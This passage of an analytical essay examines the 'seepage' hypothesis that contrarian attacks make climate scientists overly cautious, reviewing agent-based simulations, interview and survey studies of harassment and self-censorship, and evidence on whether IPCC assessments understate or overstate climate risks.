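These figures describe what newspaper readers encounter. For the simulation to apply to climatologists, they would have to give a blogger's trend the same weight as a colleague's. One in five of the messages they received would also have to come from contrarians before the effect became clear in the years after 1998. That seems unlikely for a question as basic as whether the world is warming. A high share is easier to imagine for the narrower question of whether warming had paused, which journalists kept asking, but the simulation doesn't include that question.

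### What the simulated contrarians tell the scientists

Contrarians in the model pass on their slopes before they apply their bias. The bias therefore affects only their own beliefs, and setting it to zero would have left the scientists' results the same. Lewandowsky and colleagues mention this as a conservative assumption, but it also means the experiment tests how scientists respond to colleagues who honestly report three-year trends from the Met Office's record.

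The contrarian agents report the trend over the latest three years, whatever it is. A trend fitted to three yearly values is half the difference between the last and the first. The agents would therefore have reported very rapid warming in 1998, because that year was much hotter than 1996, and cooling in 2000, when 1998 was the first of the three years. A real contrarian would have publicised only the cooling.

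This also explains why contrarians in the model could only delay agreement. Over several decades, the ups and downs of three-year trends largely cancel out, leaving the overall warming. In the second experiment, agents who used only unbiased three-year trends ended up certain of climate change. So contrarians who send such trends to scientists eventually help convince them, even if they send all the messages.

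Lewandowsky and colleagues contrast this with research in which a stubborn minority reverses the majority's opinion. A minority of 10% was enough in one theoretical study, while an experiment with people required around 25%. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that the scientists in their model held out because they had independent evidence from the temperatures. That is surely part of the reason, but the minority in the model was also passing on real evidence of warming.

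The cause of the delay is also uncertain. Contrarians differed from scientists in the number of years and the temperature record they used, and the first experiment had shown that using HadCRUT4 alone slows agreement. Some of the apparent seepage may therefore come from gaps in HadCRUT4, which is a mainstream record. Lewandowsky and colleagues could have checked this by giving both groups the same record.

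### Delay and borrowed language

Seepage in the simulation means that scientists take longer to become certain, whereas in the 2015 paper it meant that they adopt contrarians' assumptions or language. A climatologist may be certain about greenhouse warming and still call a decade of slower warming a "hiatus", as many did. The agents have no vocabulary and don't decide which questions to study. They also can't fear being called alarmists or misjudge what their colleagues think, so the model does not test the psychological processes that Lewandowsky and his co-authors proposed.

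The simulation does answer the possible objection that the seepage hypothesis accuses scientists of misconduct. Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that the delay occurred even though the simulated scientists were not corrupt, dishonest or biased. They also argue that real scientists are less ideal than the simulated ones, so the results are probably a lower bound on seepage. But real scientists also have abilities that the agents lack. For example, a climatologist can notice that a trend covers only three years and ignore it.

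Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. The agents receive no data on sea level, glaciers or migrating species, which also support the case for warming. They work for nearly 70 years, whereas real scientists retire and younger ones inherit their conclusions. They also ignore the credibility of sources. Temperature alone cannot establish the hypothesis the agents are meant to judge, because a rising trend does not show whether humans caused it.

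### When contrarians address the public

The fourth experiment added 1,000 members of the public, who also began at 1% but never looked at temperatures. They received likelihood ratios instead of slopes, so this time the contrarians' bias reached them. With warming of 0.017 °C a year and equal numbers of messages from each side, the public would learn a little more than half as fast as from scientists alone. In earlier years, when temperatures were flat, the contrarians' messages would have pushed belief down.

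The simulated public ended up agreeing with the scientists when contrarians sent messages in proportion to their numbers, even when they made up 20% of the community. When contrarians sent half of the messages, the public remained unconvinced. Lewandowsky and colleagues think the equal split best represents the United States, where about 70% of people accepted that warming was happening. But the simulated public lagged far behind real Americans, who had accepted climate change to a similar extent 20 years earlier. The result fits the common complaint about false balance in the media, but it concerns the public rather than scientists, who are the subject of the seepage hypothesis.

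### Honest results, selectively shared

Unlike the climate simulation, a model of the tobacco industry's campaign against the evidence on smoking includes the selective use of research. In 1954 the industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet emphasising research that suited the industry. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models how much such a campaign could achieve without falsifying anything.

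The simulated scientists compare an established treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Each scientist tests the treatment they currently favour, shares the results with some or all of the others and updates their beliefs using Bayes' theorem. Policy makers do no experiments and start out doubtful about the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result but passes on only those that make the new treatment look worse.

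Honest experiments can produce many misleading results by chance, which the propagandist can use. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and each scientist tries it on ten patients, about 26% of the experiments will have fewer than five successes. Twenty scientists would produce about five such results in every round. With 1,000 patients per experiment, fewer than one in 1,000 experiments would show the treatment working less than half the time.

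Under many settings, the scientists reached the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. Policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists, when the new treatment was far superior, or when the experiments were larger. They often did worse when there were more scientists but each policy maker still listened to the same number, because the propagandist then had more misleading results to choose from.

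Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist do research and publish only the favourable part. This worked best with tiny studies. A propagandist with enough money to treat 1,000 patients would do best to run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish the roughly 450 in which the treatment failed. But when the scientific community was large and the question difficult, sharing other people's results was often more effective than doing research. A "fair" journalist, who reported one result for each side in every round, slowed the policy makers' progress without reversing it.

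The policy makers in this model are naive, since they never suspect that anyone is selecting what they see. They may also count a result twice, once from the scientist and again from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the overall pattern was similar.

In the tobacco model, the propagandist does not influence what scientists believe, so there is no seepage. Climate contrarians could likewise have misled the public by publicising only the slow spells in the temperature record, without changing any climatologist's mind, so a misled public is not evidence of seepage.

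The model does suggest one way scientists' response to contrarians could do harm. When the propagandist is winning, a long scientific debate makes things worse, because it gives the propagandist more time and more results to share. If contrarians can keep climatologists publishing on a supposed pause in warming, they may gain useful quotations even from papers that reject their conclusion. This extends the tobacco model to climate science, and nobody has tested whether it holds there.

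Weatherall and colleagues argue that the tobacco industry's strategy probably helped to delay regulation, not just that it could have. They combine their simulation with historians' work on the industry's own documents, which show that it pursued this strategy deliberately. Other philosophers are more cautious about models of science in general. Šešelja, in *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, considers most of them theoretical abstractions that are mainly useful for exploring ideas, and O'Connor (2023), in *Modelling Scientific Communities*, recommends combining them with empirical research. The climate simulation has much weaker support than the tobacco model, because people dispute the historical evidence that contrarians changed scientists' conclusions.

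### Biased colleagues whom scientists can learn to distrust

An earlier model did put a biased participant among honest researchers. Holman and Bruner, in *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, simulated doctors choosing between two drugs, one of which worked 51% of the time and the other 50%. A company promoted the inferior drug and reported inflated success rates for it. Even if all the doctors started with the better drug, they could not stay with it permanently. Once none of them used the company's drug, the company was the only source of data on it, and its figures eventually persuaded a doctor to switch. That doctor's patients then provided honest data on the drug again. Six doctors who all shared their results with one another used the better drug 63% of the time, while six with fewer connections used it 42% of the time.

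Lewandowsky and colleagues found only a delay, because the simulated scientists receive new temperatures every year whatever they believe, and the contrarians report accurate trends. The assumption that everyone keeps receiving data suits climate science better than AI assessment, since the main temperature records are public. Contrarians who reported trends dishonestly would be a harder test for the scientists.

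Holman and Bruner then let the doctors give more weight to sources whose results matched their expectations. In one setting with a large bias, the doctors went from almost never using the better drug to using it 80% of the time. Strong bias was easier to resist than subtle bias because the doctors noticed it. But a few doctors kept listening to the company, because its earlier figures had shaped what they expected. Their case is much closer to the strong form of seepage than anything in the climate simulation, because an outsider has changed the standard by which a researcher judges new evidence.

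Distrust also has drawbacks. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) simulates scientists who give less weight to evidence from people whose beliefs differ from theirs. Their community could split into lasting camps even though none of its members was biased or corrupt. Climatologists who ignored everyone they disagreed with would be safe from contrarians, but they might also miss a sound objection.

Outside pressure can also change a field without changing anyone's mind. Holman and Bruner, in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that industry can bias a field by funding researchers whose methods already suit it. In their example, as Weatherall and colleagues describe it, companies funded studies that measured whether heart drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, but not studies that counted deaths. The drugs did reduce irregular heartbeats, but later turned out to have increased deaths.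 Something similar could have happened with the pause if journals, responding to public interest, favoured climatologists who already studied decade-to-decade variations. The number of papers would rise even if no scientist's views changed.

A more recent model, in Schöppl's *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* (2025), deals directly with the choice of research questions. It simulates "obfuscating" influence, which steers scientists towards experiments that are unlikely to tell them much, and "misleading" influence, which filters private research and passes on only misleading results. Schöppl concluded that industry influence is a plausible threat to scientists' collective reasoning, even under very optimistic assumptions. Obfuscating influence would describe research on the pause only if contrarians had drawn climatologists into uninformative work, but some of that research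 exposed faults in the temperature records.

None of this separates what scientists think from what they are willing to say, as a model of seepage should. *Public and private beliefs under disinformation in social networks* (2023) gives each agent a private and a public belief. "Conspirators" publicly maintain a high belief in a wrong hypothesis, whatever the evidence. In a network of 100 agents, a single conspirator prevented full consensus, although most of the others were privately certain or nearly certain of the truth. Adapting this model to climate science would mean letting scientists soften their public statements when they expect an attack, then checking whether their colleagues mistake that caution for doubt.

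## What climate scientists report about pressure and caution

Researchers can also ask scientists directly whether public attack has changed them. Sharman interviewed 63 people in Britain and New Zealand between November 2012 and March 2014, just as papers on the pause were becoming common. Thirty were climate scientists, and the rest included other academics, journalists and campaigners. Seventeen of the 63 were contrarians, including some of the climate scientists.

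Each country had recently had a public fight over climate science. In 2009, in what became known as Climategate, somebody released more than 1,000 emails and documents from the University of East Anglia without permission. In 2010 a New Zealand contrarian group asked the High Court to invalidate the country's official temperature record, which the government research institute NIWA maintains. The group lost in 2012.

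Sharman asked the climate scientists whether contrarians affected how they "do science". Of the 28 who answered directly, 19 said no and 9 said yes. But 24 of the 28 described some other effect on themselves or on their scientific community. The table shows how many scientists mentioned each of the most common effects.

| Effect | New Zealand | Britain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More caution | 8 | 10 | 18 |
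| Disruption | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| More attention to communication | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Defensiveness | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Reluctance to engage with the public | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Awareness of being a target | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Disruption was more common in New Zealand, where NIWA's scientists had spent much of their time preparing for the court case. One interviewee said it had taken working time from colleagues in the prime of their careers. In Britain, scientists told junior colleagues to expect attacks on anything they said in public. One thought that hate mail mattered less than the constant low-level criticism, and that this criticism probably put people off climate science altogether.

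The 18 scientists who mentioned caution meant several different things by it, and not all of them were saying that they understated their findings. A New Zealand scientist recalled checking everything three times for a year after Climategate. A British one wrote every email as if a hostile stranger would eventually read it, and another admitted that scientists were sometimes "not quite as open as you could be". Only the last resembles seepage. Checking a result three times makes a paper more accurate, and it might as easily show that a risk is larger than the scientist first thought.

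### Research practice and personal conduct

Far more of the scientists reported effects on themselves than on their research, so the interviews seem to support the weak form of seepage, in which only the wording changes, more than the strong form. But they support the weak form only partly, because scientists can feel pressure without borrowing their opponents' words. None of the answers that Sharman quotes mentions the pause, and she herself objected that nobody had traced "hiatus" to contrarians.

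Most of the scientists who reported an effect on their research described a harmless or even useful one. They had become more rigorous, re-examined earlier work, or chosen a project to prove a disputed result correct. One New Zealand scientist, worried that others would quote a finding out of context, said that "you can choose not to show things" or can shift the emphasis. This is closer to the strong form of the hypothesis because it changes what gets reported, but it is only one person's account.

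Sharman doubts that scientists can separate their research from their conduct so neatly. For example, answering contrarians takes time away from research. She explains the distinction as "boundary work", the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term for how scientists protect their authority by distinguishing science from everything else. A climatologist who admitted changing methods because of contrarians would give them an argument, whereas one who claimed to be careful would sound virtuous.

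This is plausible, but if a yes shows that attacks affect research and a no shows that scientists are protecting their authority, no answer could count against the theory. The 19 scientists who said no may have been right. But one of them said contrarians affected "what we think about" and how scientists explained their findings. Deciding what to think about is a large part of research, so this answer supports the seepage hypothesis better than most of the nine yeses.

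Of the contrarians, 56% believed they had affected climate science or scientists. Several said scientists had become more open or had reined in their more extreme projections. One was pleased that NIWA was now sticking to science and avoiding advocacy. The scientists and the contrarians may have been describing the same behaviour, which the scientists saw as a loss and the contrarians as an improvement.

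### Requests for scientists' emails

Contrarian groups in the United States have used open-records laws, which give the public access to government documents, to request the emails of scientists at state universities. One group, the American Tradition Institute, sought Michael Mann's emails from the University of Virginia and lost in the state's Supreme Court in 2014. Under a new name, it sued for the emails of two climate scientists at the University of Arizona. One of them, Malcolm Hughes, testified that the request had taken up at least ten weeks of his time and that several colleagues now emailed him less. In 2016 a judge called the feared "chilling effect" on scientists speculative and ordered the university to hand over the emails.

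For *Mobilizing Doubt*, Ley (2018) interviewed 12 university researchers who had received such requests. Only three studied climate, and the others worked in fields such as biotechnology, labour studies and public health. Eleven reacted badly at first, using words like "panic" and "harassment", while one welcomed the chance to correct a blogger's claims. Complying took one researcher about two hours and one of the climate researchers several weeks.

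Lewandowsky and colleagues (2019) cite these interviews as evidence that attacks can influence scientists. They report that all the respondents had changed how they communicated, that many censored themselves, and that a minority felt a chilling effect on their ability to express research ideas. Ley's own lists of who changed what include 11 of the 12 respondents, who mostly changed the medium and tone of their communication. Researchers made more phone calls, opened private email accounts and stopped joking in emails.

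Nine of the 12, including all three climate researchers, reported no chilling effect on their research or on how they discussed their findings. Nobody could give an example of a collaboration that had suffered, despite what Hughes had told the court. Ley concluded that the norms of careful scientific discussion seemed strong enough to withstand the campaigns, which is much more reassuring than the summary by Lewandowsky and colleagues.

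The interviews may understate the effect. One researcher declined to take part for fear of retaliation by the group behind the request, and others who were badly affected may have stayed away too. Ley also worries that scientists no longer risk putting half-formed ideas in emails, a loss that nobody would notice. Such requests continue. The *2025 Impact Report* (2025) from CSLDF, the legal defence fund that scientists set up during Mann's case, describes a lawsuit seeking another researcher's work and private correspondence.

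### Health researchers who changed their grant proposals

The clearest evidence that political attack changes research comes from outside climate science. In 2003 Republican members of Congress questioned several grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), mostly for studies of sexual behaviour. A congressional aide then accidentally sent the NIH a conservative Christian lobbying group's list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and no researcher lost funding.

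For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the researchers and then surveyed all 162 involved, 82 of whom replied. Half of the respondents (51%) had since removed "red flag" words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of their grant proposals, some on the advice of NIH staff. That is at least about a quarter of all the researchers under attack. Another 24% of respondents made changes beyond wording: 17% dropped studies or did not renew them, and 7% reframed their work to make it less sensitive. Four people changed jobs or left the country.

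These researchers changed their wording deliberately. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'." Most considered the change cosmetic, and it hid their subject from their critics without conceding anything to them. But one researcher included abstinence in a study despite believing that research had shown it did not work. In that case, an assumption favoured by political opponents entered the design of a study, much as the strong form of seepage supposes, except that the researcher let it in knowingly.

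The researchers also depended on the NIH for money, and few other funders could pay for such large projects. A blogger who mocks a climatologist has no comparable power. The study is therefore a better guide to what happens when politicians threaten funding than to the effects of contrarian commentary.

### Reticence among colleagues

Scientists can be overcautious without pressure from contrarians. Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, recalled testifying in a lawsuit brought by carmakers against California's air regulator. He had said that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who agreed with him publicly. He couldn't think of one on the spot, although glaciologists had seemed deeply concerned in private.

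Hansen blamed habits and incentives within science, such as journals' readiness to accept papers that are full of caveats and don't push too far. After John Mercer warned in 1978 that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, Hansen noticed that scientists who called the warning alarmist seemed to gain authority. After Hansen's 1981 paper on the effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group.

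Hansen also described a conference in the late 1980s, soon after he had told Congress that greenhouse warming had begun. Participants told the journalist Richard Kerr that most of them would say in a secret ballot that the warming had probably begun. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress things they were "reluctant to say" themselves. Pluralistic ignorance can't explain their silence, because they believed most of their colleagues agreed with them.

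Hansen admitted that he could not see how to prove that such reticence exists. If he was right that it does, some of the caution that scientists later blamed on contrarians may already have been a normal part of scientific work.

When the seepage paper appeared in 2015, two prominent climatologists said that outside attacks could affect what scientists say. Andrew Dessler wrote that critics had attacked him for his public statements, and that he couldn't help but think "this causes me to water down what I say". Kevin Trenberth said that campaigns against climate science could "absolutely influence what you do and what you write about". Shaping Tomorrow's World presented both comments as support for the paper's analysis.

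Dessler's comment is the clearest statement by a named climatologist that attacks lead him to understate, but it is tentative, and he made it after reading a paper that proposed this explanation. Trenberth was talking mainly about distraction, since he went on to say that scientists ended up debunking false claims instead of doing research. That matches the disruption described in Sharman's interviews, and it could happen even to scientists who never soften their claims.

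### Surveys of harassment

PBS's *39% of Climate Scientists Report Online Harassment* (2023) summarises a survey of 468 climate scientists by Global Witness, a campaign group. Of these scientists, 183 (39%) had experienced online abuse, as had 49% of those with more than ten published papers. About half of the 183 reported anxiety, and about half said they had become less productive. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global hating*, 41% were less likely to post about climate on social media as a result. The 39% may be too high, because scientists who had suffered abuse had more reason to answer the survey.

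Contrarians dispute what counts as harassment. When the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather said that he mostly received insults but that many colleagues, especially women, experienced much worse, a contrarian blog accused him of equating critical comments with harassment (Watts Up With That?'s *Women Climate Scientists Being Harassed, Insulted By Skeptics, Claims Berkeley Earth Researcher* (2026)). People may well disagree about where rudeness becomes abuse, but threats of physical violence are clearly more than criticism. Among those who reported abuse to Global Witness, 19% of the women and 16% of the men had received such threats, or roughly 30 of the 468 scientists.

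*Two in five scientists report harassment and intimidation*, an article on johansen.se, describes another survey, in which researchers in the humanities and social sciences reported about as much online abuse as climate scientists did. Half of the climate scientists who had experienced intimidation thought it was meant to discourage particular research and public comment on it. However, according to the article's full title, the perpetrators were often inside the scientists' own institutions.

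Lauri, Mauranen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Experiences of Silencing and Exterior Pressure among Climate and Atmospheric Scientists*, found similar experiences when they surveyed all the staff at their institute in Helsinki. They received 55 replies, from about 20% of the staff. Thirteen people had experienced pressure or attempts to silence them, mostly from within academia. Some had censored themselves or given in, while others had tried to talk to whoever was pressuring them. The thirteen are 24% of those who replied, but only about 5% of the whole staff if nobody else had a similar experience, so the survey is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

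Contrarians can also face pressure from colleagues. Some of the climate scientists Sharman interviewed were contrarians, and they complained that other climate scientists had vilified and excluded them. More generally, *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, a review of research on censorship, reports that right-leaning academics censor themselves more than left-leaning ones. An unusually cautious paper may therefore reflect its author's fear of colleagues, whichever side the author is on.

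### The United States since 2025

American climate scientists now face attacks from their own government, which pays for much of their work. The New Republic's *Trump Is Attacking Climate Science. Scientists Are Fighting Back* reports that the White House budget director, Russell Vought, called the National Center for Atmospheric Research one of the country's largest sources of "climate alarmism" when he announced a move against it. The contrarian Andy West argued in 2015 that alarmism carried little stigma among climate scientists, but an accusation of alarmism can now threaten an institute, whatever scientists think of it.

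SciOPS, a research programme at Arizona State University, asked a nationally representative sample of academic scientists about changes since January 2025. Of those surveyed, 55% had edited keywords in research proposals, close to the 51% Kempner found among researchers whom politicians had singled out. Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, an article by members of the survey team, reports that 43% had warned students or collaborators to be careful about what they said publicly. More than a third had abandoned plans for research on at least one topic.

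These figures cover all academic fields, so the share of climatologists who did the same could be higher or lower. A survey sent to 14 scientific societies in the summer of 2025 is more relevant because many respondents worked on wildlife or ecology. More than 80% said federal policies had harmed their work, according to Inside Climate News' *Fearing Retaliation, Scientists Are Struggling to Share Impacts of Federal Cuts*. The Wildlife Society, one of the 14, reports that 48% of respondents mentioned being silenced and feeling pressure to censor the language in their reports. People with a grievance were probably more likely to respond.

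Scientists also censored themselves during the first Trump administration. In a 2018 Union of Concerned Scientists survey, federal scientists reported leaving out work related to climate change without explicit orders to do so, according to Scientific American's *Government Scientists Are Censoring Themselves*. They did this because they guessed their superiors would punish such work, not because anyone had persuaded them.

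In 2015, Lewandowsky and his co-authors described climate scientists who kept talking about warming but adopted their opponents' terms without noticing. The American scientists who delete "climate change" from grant proposals are doing nearly the reverse, since they know what they have deleted and why. Most could presumably restore the words once the danger had passed. Abandoning a topic does more lasting damage because it leaves a gap in the evidence used in later assessments.

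### Influence that scientists may not notice

Interviews and surveys can detect only the influence that people are aware of and willing to admit, which is a serious limitation here because seepage is supposed to be inadvertent. A climatologist can report a conscious decision to be more careful, but one who absorbed the idea of a pause from the newspapers without noticing would have nothing to report. The third-person effect also suggests that scientists may underestimate how much they are influenced. Nineteen scientists told Sharman that contrarians had not affected their research, but for these reasons their answers are weak evidence against seepage.

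For the same reason, the scientists who reported more caution are weak evidence for the seepage hypothesis. A scientist who has suffered abuse may blame the abusers for a caveat that the evidence required anyway. Scientists can also be guarded with journalists without changing what they write in their papers, as Ley's three climate researchers believed they had been. None of these studies compared what scientists said about their caution with what they had published before and after the attacks.

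### Scientists who become more outspoken

Attacks make some scientists bolder. One of Sharman's British interviewees thought that colleagues who were constantly bullied might come to see standing up for their beliefs as a mission. One of Ley's climate researchers said that the request for emails had been an incentive "to do even more". When the health researchers found their names on the list, 10% felt pride and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. The Daily Climate's *Trump's science attacks trigger urgent warning from leading researchers* reports that nearly 2,000 leading American scientists publicly warned in 2025 that the Trump administration was dismantling US science.

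A scientist can defend the field forcefully against a named opponent and still soften claims in the next paper. Kempner found that even the researchers whose commitment had grown stronger were censoring their grant proposals. Dessler suspected in 2015 that he was watering down his statements, and ten years later he helped to organise the scientists' rebuttal of the Energy Department's report.

Whether scientists speak up also depends on their seniority and employer. Sharman found that senior scientists and those at universities worried less about engaging with the media than scientists at government-funded bodies such as the Met Office and NIWA. The American warning came from hundreds of members of the National Academies, who are mostly well-established researchers. Younger scientists on short contracts have more to lose, and those who stay silent are much harder to count than those who sign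 a public letter.

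## Whether climate assessments understate, and whether attack is the cause

If public attacks make climate scientists too cautious, risks should turn out worse than the IPCC estimated more often than they turn out milder. Researchers can check this without knowing anyone's motives, by comparing old reports with what happened later. But even a clear pattern of underestimates would not show that attacks were the cause, because scientists may be cautious for other reasons.

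### New findings in four newspapers

A one-sided attack could bias a field even if none of its scientists were afraid. Freudenburg and Muselli (2010), in *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge*, argue that when critics attack every alarming result and let the reassuring ones pass, alarming results have to meet a higher standard, and the consensus shifts towards reassurance. They took the idea from Paul Hirt's research on logging in US public forests. Industry hired experts to challenge any study that suggested cutting fewer trees, and the accepted "sustainable" level of logging ended up at more than twice what later research supported.

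To test the idea on climate, they checked whether new findings were worse or better than the consensus of the time. They took the findings from the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal*, because earlier research had shown that these papers exaggerated doubts about climate science. They searched the two hottest and two coldest months of each year in 1998–2002 and 2008, and found 137 news articles about scientific results. Of these, 15 reported that climate change or its effects were about as expected, 117 that they were worse than thought, and 5 that they were less bad, so worse findings outnumbered better ones by about 23 to 1.

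The obvious weakness is that newspapers choose what to print. Freudenburg and Muselli acknowledge that surprising findings get more attention, which would explain why so few articles reported results that were as expected. It doesn't explain the ratio of bad surprises to good ones, since good news can be surprising too, but editors may prefer bad news. If good and bad surprises had been equally common, newspapers would have had to print the bad ones 23 times as readily, which is hard to believe. It is easier to believe that bad surprises were three times as common and newspapers were eight times as likely to print them, which would give a ratio of 24 to 1.

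The articles are also weak evidence about the IPCC's own figures, because Freudenburg and Muselli classified the overall thrust of each article and did not compare its findings with particular estimates. Most of the articles (97 of 137) were about the implications of warming, such as the risk to a species, and scientists who study threatened species are mostly looking for harm. In 2019 Lewandowsky and colleagues cited the study as showing that the IPCC's fourth report, published in 2007, had been too conservative, but 106 of the 137 articles came out before that report.

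### How past projections turned out

A more direct method is to compare the IPCC's projections with later measurements. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) collected several such comparisons in *Climate change prediction*, and the table gives the main results.

| Projection | How it compared with what happened |
|---|---|
| Temperature, first report (1990) | too high |
| Temperature, next three reports taken together | about right |
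| Sea level, first report | too high |
| Sea level, second and third reports | too low |
| Summer sea ice in the Arctic, models in the fourth report | the ice shrank much faster |
| Greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost | left out of the projections |

The largest errors were in projections of ice and sea level. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. The temperature projections were fairly accurate, apart from those made in 1990. During the warming hiatus, temperature projections seemed too high, but most of the gap between projected and observed temperatures closed once researchers had corrected the temperature records and the models' inputs.

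Brysse and colleagues conclude that scientists lean towards cautious estimates, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". The record supports this conclusion for sea level and ice, but temperature projections were mostly right. This counts against the seepage hypothesis, because contrarians attacked the temperature projections relentlessly. If attacks made projections too cautious, those for temperature should have been the most understated. The comparison is unfair, though, because ice sheets are much harder to model than average global temperature.

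Hurricanes don't fit the hypothesis well either. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, researchers and contrarians argued loudly about whether warming was making storms stronger. In 2007 the IPCC judged it "more likely than not" that humans had contributed to the recent increase in intense storms. In 2010, ten experts with a wide range of views concluded it was still uncertain whether the changes exceeded natural variation. The IPCC went slightly further than these specialists did, even though the question was heavily disputed.

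The order of the errors seems to fit the seepage hypothesis better. The 1990 estimates were too high, and the later ones, written after the attacks had grown fiercer, were about right or too low. But scientists also learned a lot in those years, and they were right to lower estimates that were too high.

### The West Antarctic ice sheet

Brysse and colleagues look most closely at how the IPCC treated the West Antarctic ice sheet in its fourth report. If the ice sheet disintegrated, sea level would rise by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few thousand years. The IPCC had always relied on computer models of the ice, but in the decade before 2007 researchers saw parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than the models indicated. Some experts thought this was a temporary fluctuation, while many others began to doubt the models.

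The IPCC had at least four options: use the models anyway and explain their faults; make rough estimates by several simpler methods and publish them all; leave out future changes in ice flow and present the result as a probable minimum; or leave them out and publish an ordinary range with a caveat. It chose the last. It calculated the contributions it understood, from warming seawater, mountain glaciers and surface melting of the ice sheets, and added a small amount on the assumption that the ice would keep flowing into the sea at about its current rate.

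The result was a projected rise of 0.18–0.59 metres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Several IPCC authors told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgement they could with the available evidence, and the newer methods had missed the deadline. But the third option, labelling the same numbers as a probable minimum, needed no new research and would have given governments much more information about the risk.

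Brysse and colleagues attribute the choice to the particular group of authors, the IPCC's procedures and the state of the research, and contrarians play no part in this account. Leaving out what nobody can yet calculate would produce low estimates in any field where the unknown part can only add to the total. Brysse and colleagues suggest that groups preparing an assessment may lean towards undramatic conclusions more than individual scientists do, because the group has to agree. Later research on scientific assessments, reported in an article on Common Dreams (2019), also found that scientists tend to underestimate the severity of threats, but found no fraud or manipulation.

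### Counting cautious words

*The language of denial* (Medimorec and Pennycook, 2015) examined the IPCC's language instead of its numbers. It compared the physical science volume of the IPCC's fifth report with a rival report organised by the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that disputes mainstream climate science. The rival report imitated the IPCC's in name and form. A program counted tentative words such as "possible" and "might", and found 2.11 per 100 words in the IPCC's report and 1.72 in the contrarian one. The IPCC's report therefore had about one more tentative word in every 250 words.

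This is decent evidence against the charge that the IPCC's writing is alarmist, but much weaker evidence that attacks made the IPCC cautious, because the contrarian report was a rebuttal, and rebuttals tend to sound confident. Medimorec and Pennycook say they would need a third report, on a subject without political controversy, to tell whether the IPCC was unusually cautious. As a rough comparison, they mention that research articles in cell and molecular biology contain slightly more than 2 hedging words per 100, which is about the IPCC's rate. Cell biologists face no comparable contrarian movement, so the IPCC may just write like other scientists.

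*Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) counts the IPCC's official terms for certainty in the same volume. IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", and use a separate scale for probability, on which "likely" means at least 66%. The 3,191 terms averaged medium confidence and a probability of "likely" or "unlikely". The paper, whose co-authors include Lewandowsky, calls this remarkably conservative. It blames the IPCC's guidelines, the complexity of the climate, and seepage, which it suggests is "perhaps the major motivation" for underestimating the effects of climate change.

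They did not test that suggestion, and their other two explanations account for much of the result. The guidelines let authors state overwhelmingly supported findings as facts, without an uncertainty term, so the most certain findings never enter the average. Detail also lowers the average, so a less detailed report would have scored as more certain. For example, the IPCC stated as fact that humans and other influences have, on balance, caused the planet to take up heat, then rated ten separate contributions to that net effect, giving six of them only low or medium confidence.

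A rating of medium confidence is too cautious only if the evidence supported a higher one. One could check this by counting how many of the statements marked "likely" in an old report have held up. If about 80% have, "likely" was the right word, and if nearly all have, the report was too cautious. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted how often such words were used but did not check whether the statements held up.

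### Models that warm too fast

Some climate research has erred toward overstating warming. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The IPCC's sixth report gives a best estimate of 3 °C and a "very likely" range of 2–5 °C. But 18% of the models that research groups had prepared for that report had a sensitivity above 5 °C, according to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models*.

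The IPCC had usually treated the average of the models as its best guide to future warming. A few models with high sensitivity can raise that average. If eight models had a sensitivity of 3 °C and two had 5.5 °C, the average would be 3.5 °C. For the sixth report the IPCC instead adjusted its temperature projections to match other evidence about sensitivity, so the raw average did not affect its conclusions, as RealClimate points out. In the same post, RealClimate objects to the claim that the new models as a group "run hot", since only some of them do.

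The IPCC has discarded reassuring results as well as alarming ones. Its "likely" range for climate sensitivity was 1.5–4.5 °C in the fifth report and 2.5–4 °C in the sixth, so the bottom rose by one degree while the top fell by half a degree. A desire to avoid drama would not by itself explain why the bottom rose.

The hot models did more harm outside the IPCC. Researchers who study the effects of warming on crops or cities often kept averaging all the models, and Carbon Brief warns that many studies therefore give the hot ones too much weight.

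### A worst case that became a forecast

Critics of climate research have a stronger complaint about RCP8.5, which many researchers presented as "business as usual" although its designers meant it as a worst case. In this scenario, published in 2011, the world's carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and its coal use grows fivefold. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) places it at around the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available for a world without climate policy. Researchers mislabelled it partly because the energy modellers who designed the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them communicated badly with each other.

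This error overstated the danger, and it lasted for years in a field that supposedly leans toward understatement. Researchers may have favored the scenario, RCP8.5, partly because the effects of very strong warming are easier to distinguish from internal variability. The IPCC kept its successor, SSP5-8.5, among the five main scenarios in its sixth report, but judged such high emissions unlikely.

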